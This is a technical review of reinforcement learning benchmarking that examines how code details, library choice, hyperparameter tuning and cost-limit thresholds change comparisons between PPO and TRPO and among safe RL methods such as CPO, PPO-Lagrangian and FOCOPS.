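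On Humanoid, TRPO scores 586 and PPO with the code details scores 806. Adding the code details to TRPO raises the score by 444 points, and then switching to PPO lowers it by 224. Switching to PPO first raises the score by 88 points, and then adding the details raises it by 132. Averaged over the two orders, switching to PPO contributes −68 points and the code details contribute 288. The same calculation gives 93 points for the switch and 408 for the details on Walker2d, and 73 and 397 on Hopper, so the switch accounts for less than a fifth of PPO's lead on those two tasks.

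Engstrom and colleagues summarized the table with two other measures:

$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\; |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\text{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\; |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

Despite its name, average algorithmic improvement (AAI) is the larger of the two effects of switching methods while the code stays the same, not their average. Average code-level improvement (ACLI) is likewise the larger of the two effects of adding the code details while the method stays the same. AAI and ACLI are 224 and 444 on Humanoid, 242 and 557 on Walker2d, and 99 and 421 on Hopper. By this measure, the code matters about two to four times as much as the method.

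The paper also states that the choice of method has no significant effect on reward when the code is the same, but its numbers don't fully support that. In three of the six equal-code comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. PPO is ahead on Walker2d with the additions and on Humanoid without them, and TRPO is ahead on Humanoid with them. The other three comparisons show no clear difference. The method does seem to matter, but which one is better depends on the task and the code.

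Some of TRPO+'s 224-point lead over PPO on Humanoid may also come from its larger tuning budget. PPO used the additions as they stood in the OpenAI Baselines library, while the researchers searched for the best combination for TRPO+. They also gave TRPO+ a schedule that changed its KL limit during training, as a counterpart to learning-rate annealing. On Humanoid the two programs ended up with different settings for estimating advantages, and apparently only TRPO+ clipped its gradients. Unequal tuning doesn't affect the comparison of PPO with PPO-M, where the additions raised the score by 132, 557 and 371 points.

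### PPO without clipping

If the additions account for most of PPO's performance, PPO might not need its clipping rule. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with PPO-NoClip, which keeps the additions but sets the clipping range so wide that clipping never happens. It scored 831 on Humanoid, 2,867 on Walker2d and 2,371 on Hopper, beating PPO-M, which has clipping but no additions, on all three tasks. It roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid but was 425 points behind on Walker2d.

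This version also had its combination of additions chosen by search, unlike full PPO. Its policy learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's, depending on the task. Smaller steps keep the policy close to the previous one, so the low learning rate may have had some of the same effect as clipping.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) came to a more favorable view of clipping. They implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. For each experiment, they sampled random combinations of related choices, trained each with three seeds, and compared the 95th percentile of the scores, which is about the best score a researcher could expect from 20 tries. PPO's clipped objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the other. Two objectives that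 put no comparable limit on the update did worse on all five. They didn't test TRPO's update, so their results support limiting the update but don't show whether clipping does so better than TRPO's method.

It did test most of the additions. Observation normalization was crucial on every task except Hopper. Annealing helped on four tasks, but the gain was very small except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it was 15%. Gradient clipping helped slightly, and value clipping made results worse. The most surprising result was that smaller starting weights in the policy network's last layer raised the Humanoid score by 66%. Papers rarely mention how they set those weights.

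The two studies found different effects from rescaling the value network's targets. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, a form of rescaling helped on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it significantly hurt performance on Walker2d but was crucial on Humanoid. They suggest that the Walker2d results may differ because they had switched value clipping off. If so, the effect of one addition depends on whether another is present, and testing additions one at a time can give the wrong answer.

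### One algorithm in several codebases

Researchers had reason before 2020 to suspect that code differences affected these comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared three TRPO programs: the original, one from a library called rllab, and one from OpenAI Baselines. Each program had five runs, with the same network sizes and, as far as the code allowed, the same settings. On Half-Cheetah they scored 1,939, 834 and 205, in that order. PPO from OpenAI Baselines scored 2,201, so its lead over TRPO was 262, 1,367 or 1,996 points, depending on the TRPO program. On Hopper the three scored 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, against PPO's 2,790. The Baselines version of TRPO, the worst of the three on Half-Cheetah, was the best on Hopper and slightly ahead of PPO.

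Some of the causes were visible in the code. For instance, the rllab program predicted future reward with a simple linear model, while the others used a neural network.

The same study also compared PPO and TRPO on four tasks, mainly using the Baselines code. TRPO had the higher average on three of them, and the confidence intervals were clearly separate on two of those three, Hopper and Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot). So even in 2017, not every laboratory could reproduce PPO's advantage.

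Differences between random seeds also made algorithms harder to compare. The study's two groups of five TRPO runs on Half-Cheetah were identical except for their seeds, yet their results differed with an average $t$ of −9.09 over the course of training and a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look lopsided, so we can't tell from this example how often seeds alone produce an apparent winner. The researchers also noted that some published papers reported only their best two, three or five runs.

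The official PPO code has changed over time. The 2022 guide lists scores on the Atari game Breakout of about 275 for the 2017 version, 114 for a 2018 version and 409 for the January 2020 version. To reproduce the January 2020 version, its writers had to match 37 details: 13 that apply to every task, nine for Atari games, nine for robot control, five for networks with a memory, and one for actions made up of several parts. One is a small constant in the optimizer that the PPO paper doesn't mention and that users can't change through the program's options. Another makes the agent press the fire button at the start of some games, and apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where it came from. The writers also copied the way the code handles episodes that run out of time, which they considered wrong, because correcting it could have changed the results.

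The guide also collects PPO scores from other libraries. The libraries that closely follow the 2020 version report fairly similar results, and the others vary more. But the runs also differ in length, number of seeds and simulator version, so the guide's table doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the code.

A later study, *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), controlled these better. It ran five popular PPO programs on 56 Atari games with matching hyperparameters and five runs per game. Half of all runs with three of the programs beat a professional human player's score, compared with fewer than 15% of runs with the other two, from the libraries RLlib and Tianshou. Yet the 2022 guide lists a Breakout score of about 400 for Tianshou's PPO, as good as the official code's. A library's published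 score evidently doesn't guarantee that another laboratory will get the same performance.

The three better programs performed about equally on average but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three such differences. Hundal and colleagues then read the source code and found that one program allowed longer episodes than the other two. Setting the same maximum episode length removed the differences on three games. They also found two discrepancies in how the programs clipped and averaged gradients, but these did not matter.

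They also repeated an earlier study of DDPG, another reinforcement learning algorithm, using a different implementation of the algorithm. Two of the three conclusions they checked changed. In a literature review, they found 23 papers, published from 2017 to 2024, that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable.

### A second comparison with equal additions

In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) proposed a new algorithm and used PPO and TRPO as baselines. They ran both baselines with and without five of the additions: value clipping, reward normalization, observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and annealing. The versions with the additions also used generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a better way of estimating advantages. Each average comes from five runs of ten million steps.

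| Task | TRPO v. PPO, without additions | TRPO v. PPO, with additions and GAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,382 v. 1,281 | 1,979 v. 2,051 |
| Walker2d | 2,454 v. 424 | 4,473 v. 1,490 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,726 v. 617 | 3,751 v. 2,041 |
| Ant | 1,716 v. −40 | 4,682 v. 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 v. 448 | 4,414 v. 529 |
| Humanoid Standup | 100,408 v. 96,068 | 149,847 v. 97,223 |

TRPO beats PPO in most of Tomar and colleagues' table, but the two are tied on Humanoid without the additions, and PPO is slightly ahead on Hopper with them. Their conclusion that TRPO consistently beats PPO in both conditions is therefore too strong.

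PPO's scores are strikingly low. With the additions it reached 1,490 on Walker2d, less than half of the 3,292 that Engstrom and colleagues obtained. The length of training partly explains this. On Ant both algorithms scored about 1,000 after a million steps, but after that TRPO kept improving while PPO got worse. Tomar and colleagues took PPO's settings from its original paper, which trained for a million steps, and nothing indicates that they retuned them for a run ten times as long. Their result is good evidence that PPO with those settings is unstable in long runs, but weaker evidence about PPO tuned for ten million steps. Although both algorithms got the same additions, their settings may not have been equally suitable.

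Neither algorithm is the general winner across the two studies. When both algorithms include the additions, TRPO leads on Humanoid in both studies and Hopper is close in both, but on Walker2d PPO leads by 242 points in one study and TRPO leads by 2,983 in the other. The narrower finding that PPO's clipping rule does not explain most of the lead that made it famous has held up. Each PPO update still takes less computation than a TRPO update, and the 2022 guide recommends PPO for that reason.

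### When a code detail belongs to the method

Calling the additions a confound assumes that they aren't part of PPO. Engstrom and colleagues' own measurements could be used to argue that they are. They tracked the average KL divergence between successive policies on Humanoid. In PPO-M it rose throughout training, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both used the same clipping rule, so the additions changed how far the policy moved in each update, which is what PPO is designed to limit.

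Network size can have the same kind of effect. When *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* replaced PPO's two policy layers of 64 units with layers of 400 and 300, PPO's score fell from 2,201 to −1,180 on Half-Cheetah and from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper. The KL divergence of its updates was about 33 times higher on average with the large network. The original TRPO program, which checks the divergence directly, scored 1,791 on Half-Cheetah and 2,980 on Hopper with the large network, close to its results with the small one. The clipping rule, learning rate, network and reward scale together determine how far each PPO update moves the policy.

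Whether the additions are a confound therefore depends on the claim. Someone choosing a program to train a robot can fairly compare PPO and TRPO as they come, and for that purpose PPO's 220-point lead on Humanoid is valid. But researchers concluded from PPO's success that clipping the ratio works better than constraining the KL divergence. For that claim the additions are a confound, because TRPO could have had them too, and only the rows of the two-by-two table where both methods have the same code are relevant.

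A comparison of update rules should give both algorithms every code detail that both can use, such as reward scaling or better starting weights. Some details, such as learning-rate annealing, are harder to transfer. TRPO doesn't set the size of its policy updates with a learning rate, so Engstrom and colleagues had to devise the changing KL limit as a substitute. Another team might have chosen a different substitute or none, and TRPO+ would probably have scored differently.

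Researchers also differ on which components belong to the algorithm and which are code details. Engstrom and colleagues treated GAE as part of both PPO and TRPO and used it in all four of their versions. Tomar and colleagues counted it as an extra and removed it from their basic versions. The 2022 guide labels it theory, not a code-level optimisation. "PPO without the additions" therefore refers to different algorithms in the Engstrom and Tomar papers, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

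Giving both methods identical details isn't always fair, because a detail can suit one method better than the other. The additions raised TRPO's Humanoid score by 444 points and PPO's by 132, but on Walker2d they raised TRPO's score by 259 and PPO's by 557. It would be fairer to choose the details for each method separately, from the same list and with the same number of tries. Engstrom and colleagues allowed that choice for TRPO+ but not for PPO.

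Readers who disagree about whether the code additions are part of the method can still use the two-by-two design, because it reports all four scores and they can pick the comparison that matches their question. It also needs relatively few training runs, because it treats the additions as a single bundle. Testing every combination of nine additions would require, for each algorithm, 512 versions and 2,560 training runs per task with five seeds, before any tuning. But because the additions are bundled, a two-by-two table can show that they mattered without showing which ones did.

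## One safe reinforcement learning algorithm in several code libraries

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) extends TRPO to safe reinforcement learning by adding a cost limit to every update. Its inventors reported in 2017 that it kept simulated robots closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty weight during training. In 2019, one of them helped run a larger test in which Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit and CPO didn't. A 2023 study ran both kinds of method in several code libraries, and CPO did better in one library and worse in two others.

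### How CPO keeps an update within the limit

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the most reward among those that meet the cost limit and stay close to the current policy, $\pi_k$. The difficulty is that nobody knows a new policy's cost until the agent has run it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimate it from experience that the current policy has already collected:

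$$J_C(\pi) \approx J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E[A_C]$$

The cost advantage, $A_C$, is the advantage calculated for cost instead of reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later events. As in TRPO, the estimate is good only near the current policy, so CPO keeps the limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence. Achiam and colleagues proved that one such update can exceed the cost limit $d$ by at most:

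$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With the settings from the CPO experiments, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. Even if $\epsilon_C$ were only 0.01, the policy's cost could exceed the limit by 56, and the limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee much at these settings, and CPO's safety depends on how well its approximations work.

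The code has to approximate further, because solving the problem exactly for a neural network costs too much. It treats reward and cost as straight lines around the current weights and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve. If $x$ is the change in the weights, the problem becomes:

$$\max_x \; g^T x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^T x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^T H x \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ is the current policy's cost minus the limit, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the KL divergence. The solution is:

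$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

CPO calculates $\lambda$, which sets the step length, and the Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ from scratch at every update. It approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with an iterative procedure called the conjugate gradient method, and never inverts $H$ directly. The policy for the simulated humanoid had about 9,000 weights, so $H$ would have had about 81 million entries.

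Because of these approximations, the proposed step may break the limit, so a line search shortens it until estimates from the collected data satisfy both constraints. When $c > 0$ and $c^2 > 2\delta\, b^T H^{-1} b$, the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step can bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

Two programmers could follow this description and still write different programs, because they have to decide how many conjugate gradient iterations to run, how quickly the line search shortens a step and what to do if no step passes. They also have to choose settings for estimating $A_C$. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their advantage estimator greatly exaggerated the cost gradient for the more complex robots and led to unsafe steps.

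### Opposite results in 2017 and 2019

The baseline in 2017 was primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which carries its multiplier over from one update to the next:

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

PDO otherwise took the same kind of step as CPO, so it was very similar to what later papers call TRPO-Lagrangian. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip. They also trained the point mass and the ant to collect apples while avoiding bombs. They used five seeds for the point mass and ten for the others. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on every task. PDO usually reached the limit eventually, but often over- or under-corrected first. On the ant's circle task, its cost spiked when the robot learned to run.

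Both methods used the same networks, batch sizes, KL limit and line search, which is more careful than many comparisons, but the tuning was less even. Achiam and colleagues tried only two values of PDO's learning rate $\alpha$, 0.001 and 0.01. The larger one worked better, and they tried nothing higher. They point out that CPO has no such rate to tune, which is an advantage, but their curves don't show whether a better-tuned PDO would have matched CPO.

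On all but one task, both methods constrained a padded cost, which was the actual cost plus the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. The main graphs showed this padded cost instead of the actual one. In a separate experiment on the actual cost, the padding made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, though CPO nearly met the limit without it.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. It has 18 tasks with safety constraints, in which three kinds of robot reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards whose positions change every episode. Ray and colleagues measured violation as how far the final cost exceeded the limit, and scaled all scores so that ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, scored 1. CPO had a reward of 0.78 and a violation of 0.59.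 TRPO-Lagrangian had 0.33 and 0.02, and PPO-Lagrangian had 0.24 and 0.03. CPO earned far more reward, but Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that broke the limit below every agent that met it. On the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian methods met the limit mostly by learning almost nothing, with rewards of 0.05 and zero.

Each method had three seeds per task, or 54 runs in all, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Ray and colleagues wrote that their result contradicted the 2017 paper. They concluded that the new tasks were harder and that CPO's approximation errors kept it from meeting the limit. Joshua Achiam was a lead author of both papers, so the result didn't come from a rival who misunderstood CPO.

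Besides changing the tasks, the 2019 study used new code and larger networks, left out the failure predictor that had added to the cost, and tuned each class of algorithm by hand without reporting the number of settings tried. Nobody ran the 2017 code on the new tasks or the new code on the old ones, which would have separated the effect of the tasks from that of the code.

Some of the difference probably comes from the methods themselves. When a Lagrangian agent stays over the cost limit, its multiplier keeps growing until the cost falls, whatever caused the excess. CPO recalculates its multiplier at each update from estimated gradients, so if those estimates are consistently wrong in one direction, it can repeat the same error and settle above the limit. This may also make CPO more sensitive than a Lagrangian method to details of the code.

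### Three libraries, two orders

SafePO is a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms that Ji and colleagues released with Safety-Gymnasium. To check its code, they compared four of its algorithms with older implementations from OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents (released with Safety Gym), the RL-Safety-Algorithms library, and the original FOCOPS code. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS, which first finds the best permitted policy without regard to the neural network, then fits the network to that policy. The method uses only first derivatives.

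The comparison covered ten tasks, four in which a robot navigates among hazards and six in which it must not run too fast. Ji and colleagues divided each reward by PPO's reward and each cost by the limit of 25, so a cost above 1 is a violation. Their summary score is the average reward divided by the average cost:

| Method | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Original code |
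|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 | – |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.41 | – | – |
| FOCOPS | 0.52 | – | – | 0.39 |

CPO beats TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO but loses to it in both older libraries. CPO's score varies by 0.39 across the three libraries, three times the 0.13 range among the four methods within SafePO.

The ratio is a strange way to score safe agents, however. An agent with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.25 gets 2.0, while one with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 1.0 gets 0.8. Both respect the limit, and the second does the task better. The ratio rewards agents for staying far below the limit, which the constrained problem doesn't ask them to do. Other summaries of the same ten tasks give a different picture:

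| CPO v. TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 v. 0.52 | 0.46 v. 0.35 | 0.25 v. 0.38 |
| Average cost | 0.90 v. 1.02 | 1.73 v. 0.87 | 1.49 v. 0.82 |
| Average excess over the limit | 0.21 v. 0.19 | 0.82 v. 0.08 | 0.59 v. 0.04 |
| Tasks within the limit | 6 v. 5 | 3 v. 7 | 5 v. 8 |

CPO's lead in SafePO comes entirely from the humanoid running task, where its cost was 0.01 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 2.38. Without that task, the ratios become 0.48 and 0.57, and TRPO-Lagrangian wins in all three libraries. Ji and colleagues report results "over 3 seeds" and give no measure of spread. If there were only three seeds, a single failed run could have produced the 2.38. The reversal is therefore fragile, and it is safer to conclude that the two methods are about level in SafePO and that TRPO-Lagrangian keeps much closer to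 the limit in the older libraries.

Part of the 2019 result replicates across libraries. On the four navigation tasks, CPO exceeded the cost limit in every library and always had a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian. The size of the excess varied, with CPO's average cost on these tasks at 2.8 times the limit in Safety Starter Agents, 2.5 times in RL-Safety-Algorithms and 1.5 times in SafePO.

SafePO's results on a larger set of tasks also suggest that CPO's performance depends on the library. Nine of those tasks use the same robots and goals as the easier half of Safety Gym. If we apply Ray and colleagues' formula to SafePO's average scores on those nine, CPO's violation is 0.08, compared with 0.76 in 2019, and its reward is 0.62, compared with 0.95. TRPO-Lagrangian's violation is 0.02, as it was in 2019, and its reward is almost the same (0.52 and 0.51). Safety-Gymnasium also updated the physics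 software and adjusted two of the robots, so the library may not explain all of the change in CPO's results. But if those updates had made the tasks easier or harder, TRPO-Lagrangian's reward would probably have changed too.

### Code or settings?

Ji and colleagues say they implemented each algorithm strictly according to its original paper and checked the code line by line against any established programs. If they did, much of the variation in CPO's results must come from details that the CPO paper leaves open, errors in the older libraries, or differences in settings.

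SafePO runs CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with closely matched settings, including a KL limit of 0.01, batches of 20,000 steps, 15 conjugate gradient iterations and the same learning rate for the value networks. Ji and colleagues don't list the settings they used for the older libraries, so a gap between two columns of their table may reflect tuning as well as code. They also built SafePO and used this test to show that it "outperforms or achieves comparable performance", so they had less reason to tune the older libraries.

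Some scores suggest that the older programs used unsuitable settings or lacked a useful implementation detail. On the humanoid task, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian earned 5–7% of PPO's reward in Safety Starter Agents and 71–72% in SafePO. The three methods have different update rules, so their low scores in Safety Starter Agents more likely come from something they share, such as network size or input scaling.

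Which implementation of FOCOPS does better depends on the tasks. On the six speed-limit tasks, the original code met the cost limit every time and had a higher average reward than SafePO's version (0.60 v. 0.55) at a lower average cost (0.47 v. 0.66). On the navigation tasks, the original's average cost was 3.4 times the limit and SafePO's was 1.2 times. SafePO's version does better overall only when the navigation tasks are included. Zhang and colleagues developed FOCOPS for robot locomotion, which is the kind of task their code did well on.

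### What a shared library fixes

If every method runs in one library, a new method and its baselines can use the same networks, advantage estimates, logging and evaluation. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, argues for a unified platform for this reason. Many researchers now use OmniSafe, a library from the Peking University group that also made SafePO. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* page lists CPO, FOCOPS and many other published methods.

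Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) show the benefit of using one library in *CSPO*. Their method adds a correction to PPO-Lagrangian that takes effect only when the agent is over the limit. A setting $\alpha$ controls the correction's strength, and with $\alpha = 0$ the method becomes PPO-Lagrangian. They ran it and 11 baselines in OmniSafe on nine tasks with five seeds each. Comparing the new method with PPO-Lagrangian therefore comes close to changing only one component of the code. Comparing the 2017 result with the 2019 result does not.

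In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) also adapted all their baselines from OmniSafe. All eight of their safe baselines, including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, are among the 11 that Belouadah and colleagues used.

### What a shared library introduces

This overlap makes the two papers easier to compare but less independent. If OmniSafe's version of CPO had a bug, both papers would underrate CPO, and their agreement would look like confirmation. More papers using the same code would repeat the error without making it easier to notice. Such bugs do occur in code written to make comparisons fair. In Li's framework for training language models, one component ignored the random seed. Using a second library helps less if both libraries contain code copied from the same source. *GUARD* builds partly on Spinning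 Up, a collection of teaching code, and so did the PPO program that Ray and colleagues used.

Default settings spread in the same way, and they can distort comparisons even when the code has no bugs. Ji and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, yet SafePO lists one default for each across its single-agent tasks. If a paper tunes its own method but runs the baselines on defaults, the comparison is uneven even when the methods share the same code.

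PPO-Lagrangian's scores differ greatly even between the two libraries from Peking University. The table below gives reward, with cost in brackets. The cost limit is 25 throughout, and the last two columns come from Belouadah and colleagues.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian in SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe | CSPO in OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,025 (0.0) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,008 (15.5) |
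| Hopper | 1,348 (22.3) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Car, reach goals | 14.6 (9.8) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Point, reach goals | 12.5 (37.6) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |

OmniSafe's version scores much lower on the two running tasks and much higher on the two navigation tasks. On Half-Cheetah, CSPO beats the OmniSafe baseline by 167 points, but SafePO's published score for the same baseline is 1,017 points above CSPO's. A lead over "PPO-Lagrangian" in one library is therefore a lead only over that library's version, with the settings used in that experiment. The scores don't show that CSPO would lose to SafePO's version under the same conditions, because the studies averaged their scores differently and may have trained for different lengths of time.

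Results from the same library can also differ on whether an algorithm meets its cost limit. Hazra and colleagues report that FOCOPS and another method, PCPO, earned high rewards on the Ant and Half-Cheetah tasks but struggled to meet the limit of 25. Belouadah and colleagues used the same limit and took their baselines from the same library, but measured an average cost of 20.3 for FOCOPS on Half-Cheetah and 18.5 for PCPO on Ant.

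## How tuning and cost limits reorder safe reinforcement learning methods

A shared library removes most differences in code, but researchers still have to choose each method's settings and the cost limit. Either choice can change which method ranks first. For Lagrangian methods, an important setting is how quickly training adjusts the multiplier, which is the weight on cost.

### Updating the multiplier

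PPO-Lagrangian trains its policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. After each batch of experience, it updates the multiplier $\lambda$ by gradient ascent, adding the learning rate $\eta$ times the violation, $J_C - d$, and setting any negative result to zero. PDO used the same rule in the 2017 comparison with CPO. Many programs also divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep policy updates from growing with the multiplier. At $\lambda = 9$, reward then has only a tenth of the total weight, and the agent learns little about its task.

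A toy agent illustrates the effect of these settings. Its cost starts at 65. Under a constant multiplier $\lambda$, the cost would settle at $\max(0, 65 - 20\lambda)$, and each update moves it halfway from its current value to that level. The limit is 25, so the right multiplier is 2.

| Starting $\lambda$ | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ in the first five updates | Cost after each update |
|---|---|---|---|
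| 0 | 0.001 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.19 | 64.6, 64.0, 63.3, 62.6, 61.8 |
| 10 | 0.001 | about 10 throughout | 32.5, 16.3, 8.1, 4.1, 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.0, 3.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 45, 25, 15, 15, 20 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 8.0, 9.5, 7.8, 4.4, 0.2 | 32.5, 16.3, 8.1, 4.1, 32.7 |

The first agent is unsafe for a long time, and its cost is still about 40 after 50 updates. The second is overly cautious, and because its multiplier can fall by at most 0.025 per update, it needs about 270 more updates before it takes any risk. The third overshoots, becomes too cautious, and then drifts back over the limit. The fourth agent's multiplier swings from one extreme to the other.

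Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\partial_k\big)$$

$\Delta_k = J_C - d$ is the current violation. The integral $I_k$ is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero, and $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the update is ordinary gradient ascent with learning rate $K_I$. The proportional term reacts to a violation immediately and relaxes once the violation ends. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. If the third toy agent keeps $K_I = 0.05$ and adds $K_P = 0.05$, its costs become 32.5, 21.3, 23.1, 24.1 and 24.5, with almost no oscillation.

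Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of values for the learning rate $K_I$ on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. Under gradient ascent, raising $K_I$ made the cost oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but high values also lowered the reward. Adding a proportional term reduced total violations for every $K_I$ below about 0.1 and made little difference above that. The size of PID's advantage therefore depends on the baseline's learning rate.

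A learning rate that works well in one program can work poorly in another. If all rewards are ten times larger, the right values for the multiplier, its starting point and all three gains ($K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$) are also ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then looked nearly identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

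The units of the multiplier's learning rate also differ. *CRAX* uses a rate of 3 but applies it to the cost per time step, which on a 1,000-step task equals 0.003 per unit of episode cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, used 0.00001 in a program that updates much more often. They found that raising the rate could degrade performance dramatically, and they recommend keeping it far below the policy's learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the OmniSafe library's documentation, warns that a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to violations. The library also lets users choose the multiplier's optimiser. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each step by the typical size of recent ones, so the same reported rate can produce quite different behaviour.

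New methods often add their own settings. For CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues set the correction strength to 0.85 on running tasks and 0.3 on navigation tasks. They acknowledge that the best value depends on the task and propose a rule that sets it automatically.

### Seven safe methods on 24 tasks

*CRAX* reports one of the larger recent comparisons. Its simulator runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to train every method for 500 million steps with ten seeds on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In some tasks, a wheel-less "point" robot reaches goals, pushes a block or circles a fixed point. In others, different robots walk within a speed limit, walk under a low ceiling, step around hazards, keep some of their feet off the ground, or reach for a target with a two-link arm. The cost limit is 25 throughout.

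Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, serves as a reference for seven safe methods. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. PPOLag is PPO-Lagrangian, and PPOPID is its PID version. PPOSauté shows the agent its remaining cost allowance. P3O raises a penalty while the agent is over the limit and lowers it afterwards. CRPO switches between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost. FOCOPS is the two-stage method from 2020. A method wins a task if it has the highest reward among those with a cost below 25.

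| Method | Wins out of 24 | Tasks with cost below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% |

No method dominates, and different methods lead in the two columns. Both columns also depend on a sharp cost cutoff of 25. Several methods steer the cost towards that limit, so chance can decide whether they end up above or below it. On the easiest goal-reaching task, FOCOPS had the highest reward (37.2) but a cost of 25.1, so PPOLag won with 34.3. If a cost of up to 25.5 counted as safe, three of the 24 winners would change. CRPO would rise from three wins to five, and FOCOPS would fall from six to five. On the middle level, PPOPID's safety score was 50%, compared with 100% for PPOLag, but all four of PPOPID's failures were by 1.5 points or less.

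On two of the easiest-level tasks, walking under a ceiling and stepping around hazards, even PPO, which ignores the cost limit, stayed below it. PPO did best on the ceiling task, with a reward of 5,230 compared with 2,793 for PPOLag. Since an agent can meet the limit on these two tasks while ignoring it, they don't test safety and mostly compare how well each method learns to walk.

### What one PPO setting did

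FOCOPS did best on the block-pushing task, Point Push, at all three difficulty levels. At the easiest level it scored 64.3, against 47.7 for P3O, 26.6 for PPOLag and 17.2 for PPOPID. *CRAX* took its PPO settings from Brax, a simulator whose defaults had been tuned for walking without constraints. Those defaults include a clipping range of 0.3, a setting that FOCOPS doesn't use.

*CRAX* then varied one setting at a time on three tasks, training each version for 300 million steps with three seeds. The table gives the reward with clipping at 0.3 and at 0.1. The last column gives the best FOCOPS score from a further sweep of FOCOPS settings, which ran for 500 million steps.

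| Task | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS, default | FOCOPS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 | 37.9 |
| Point Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 | 71.2 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 | 131.0 |

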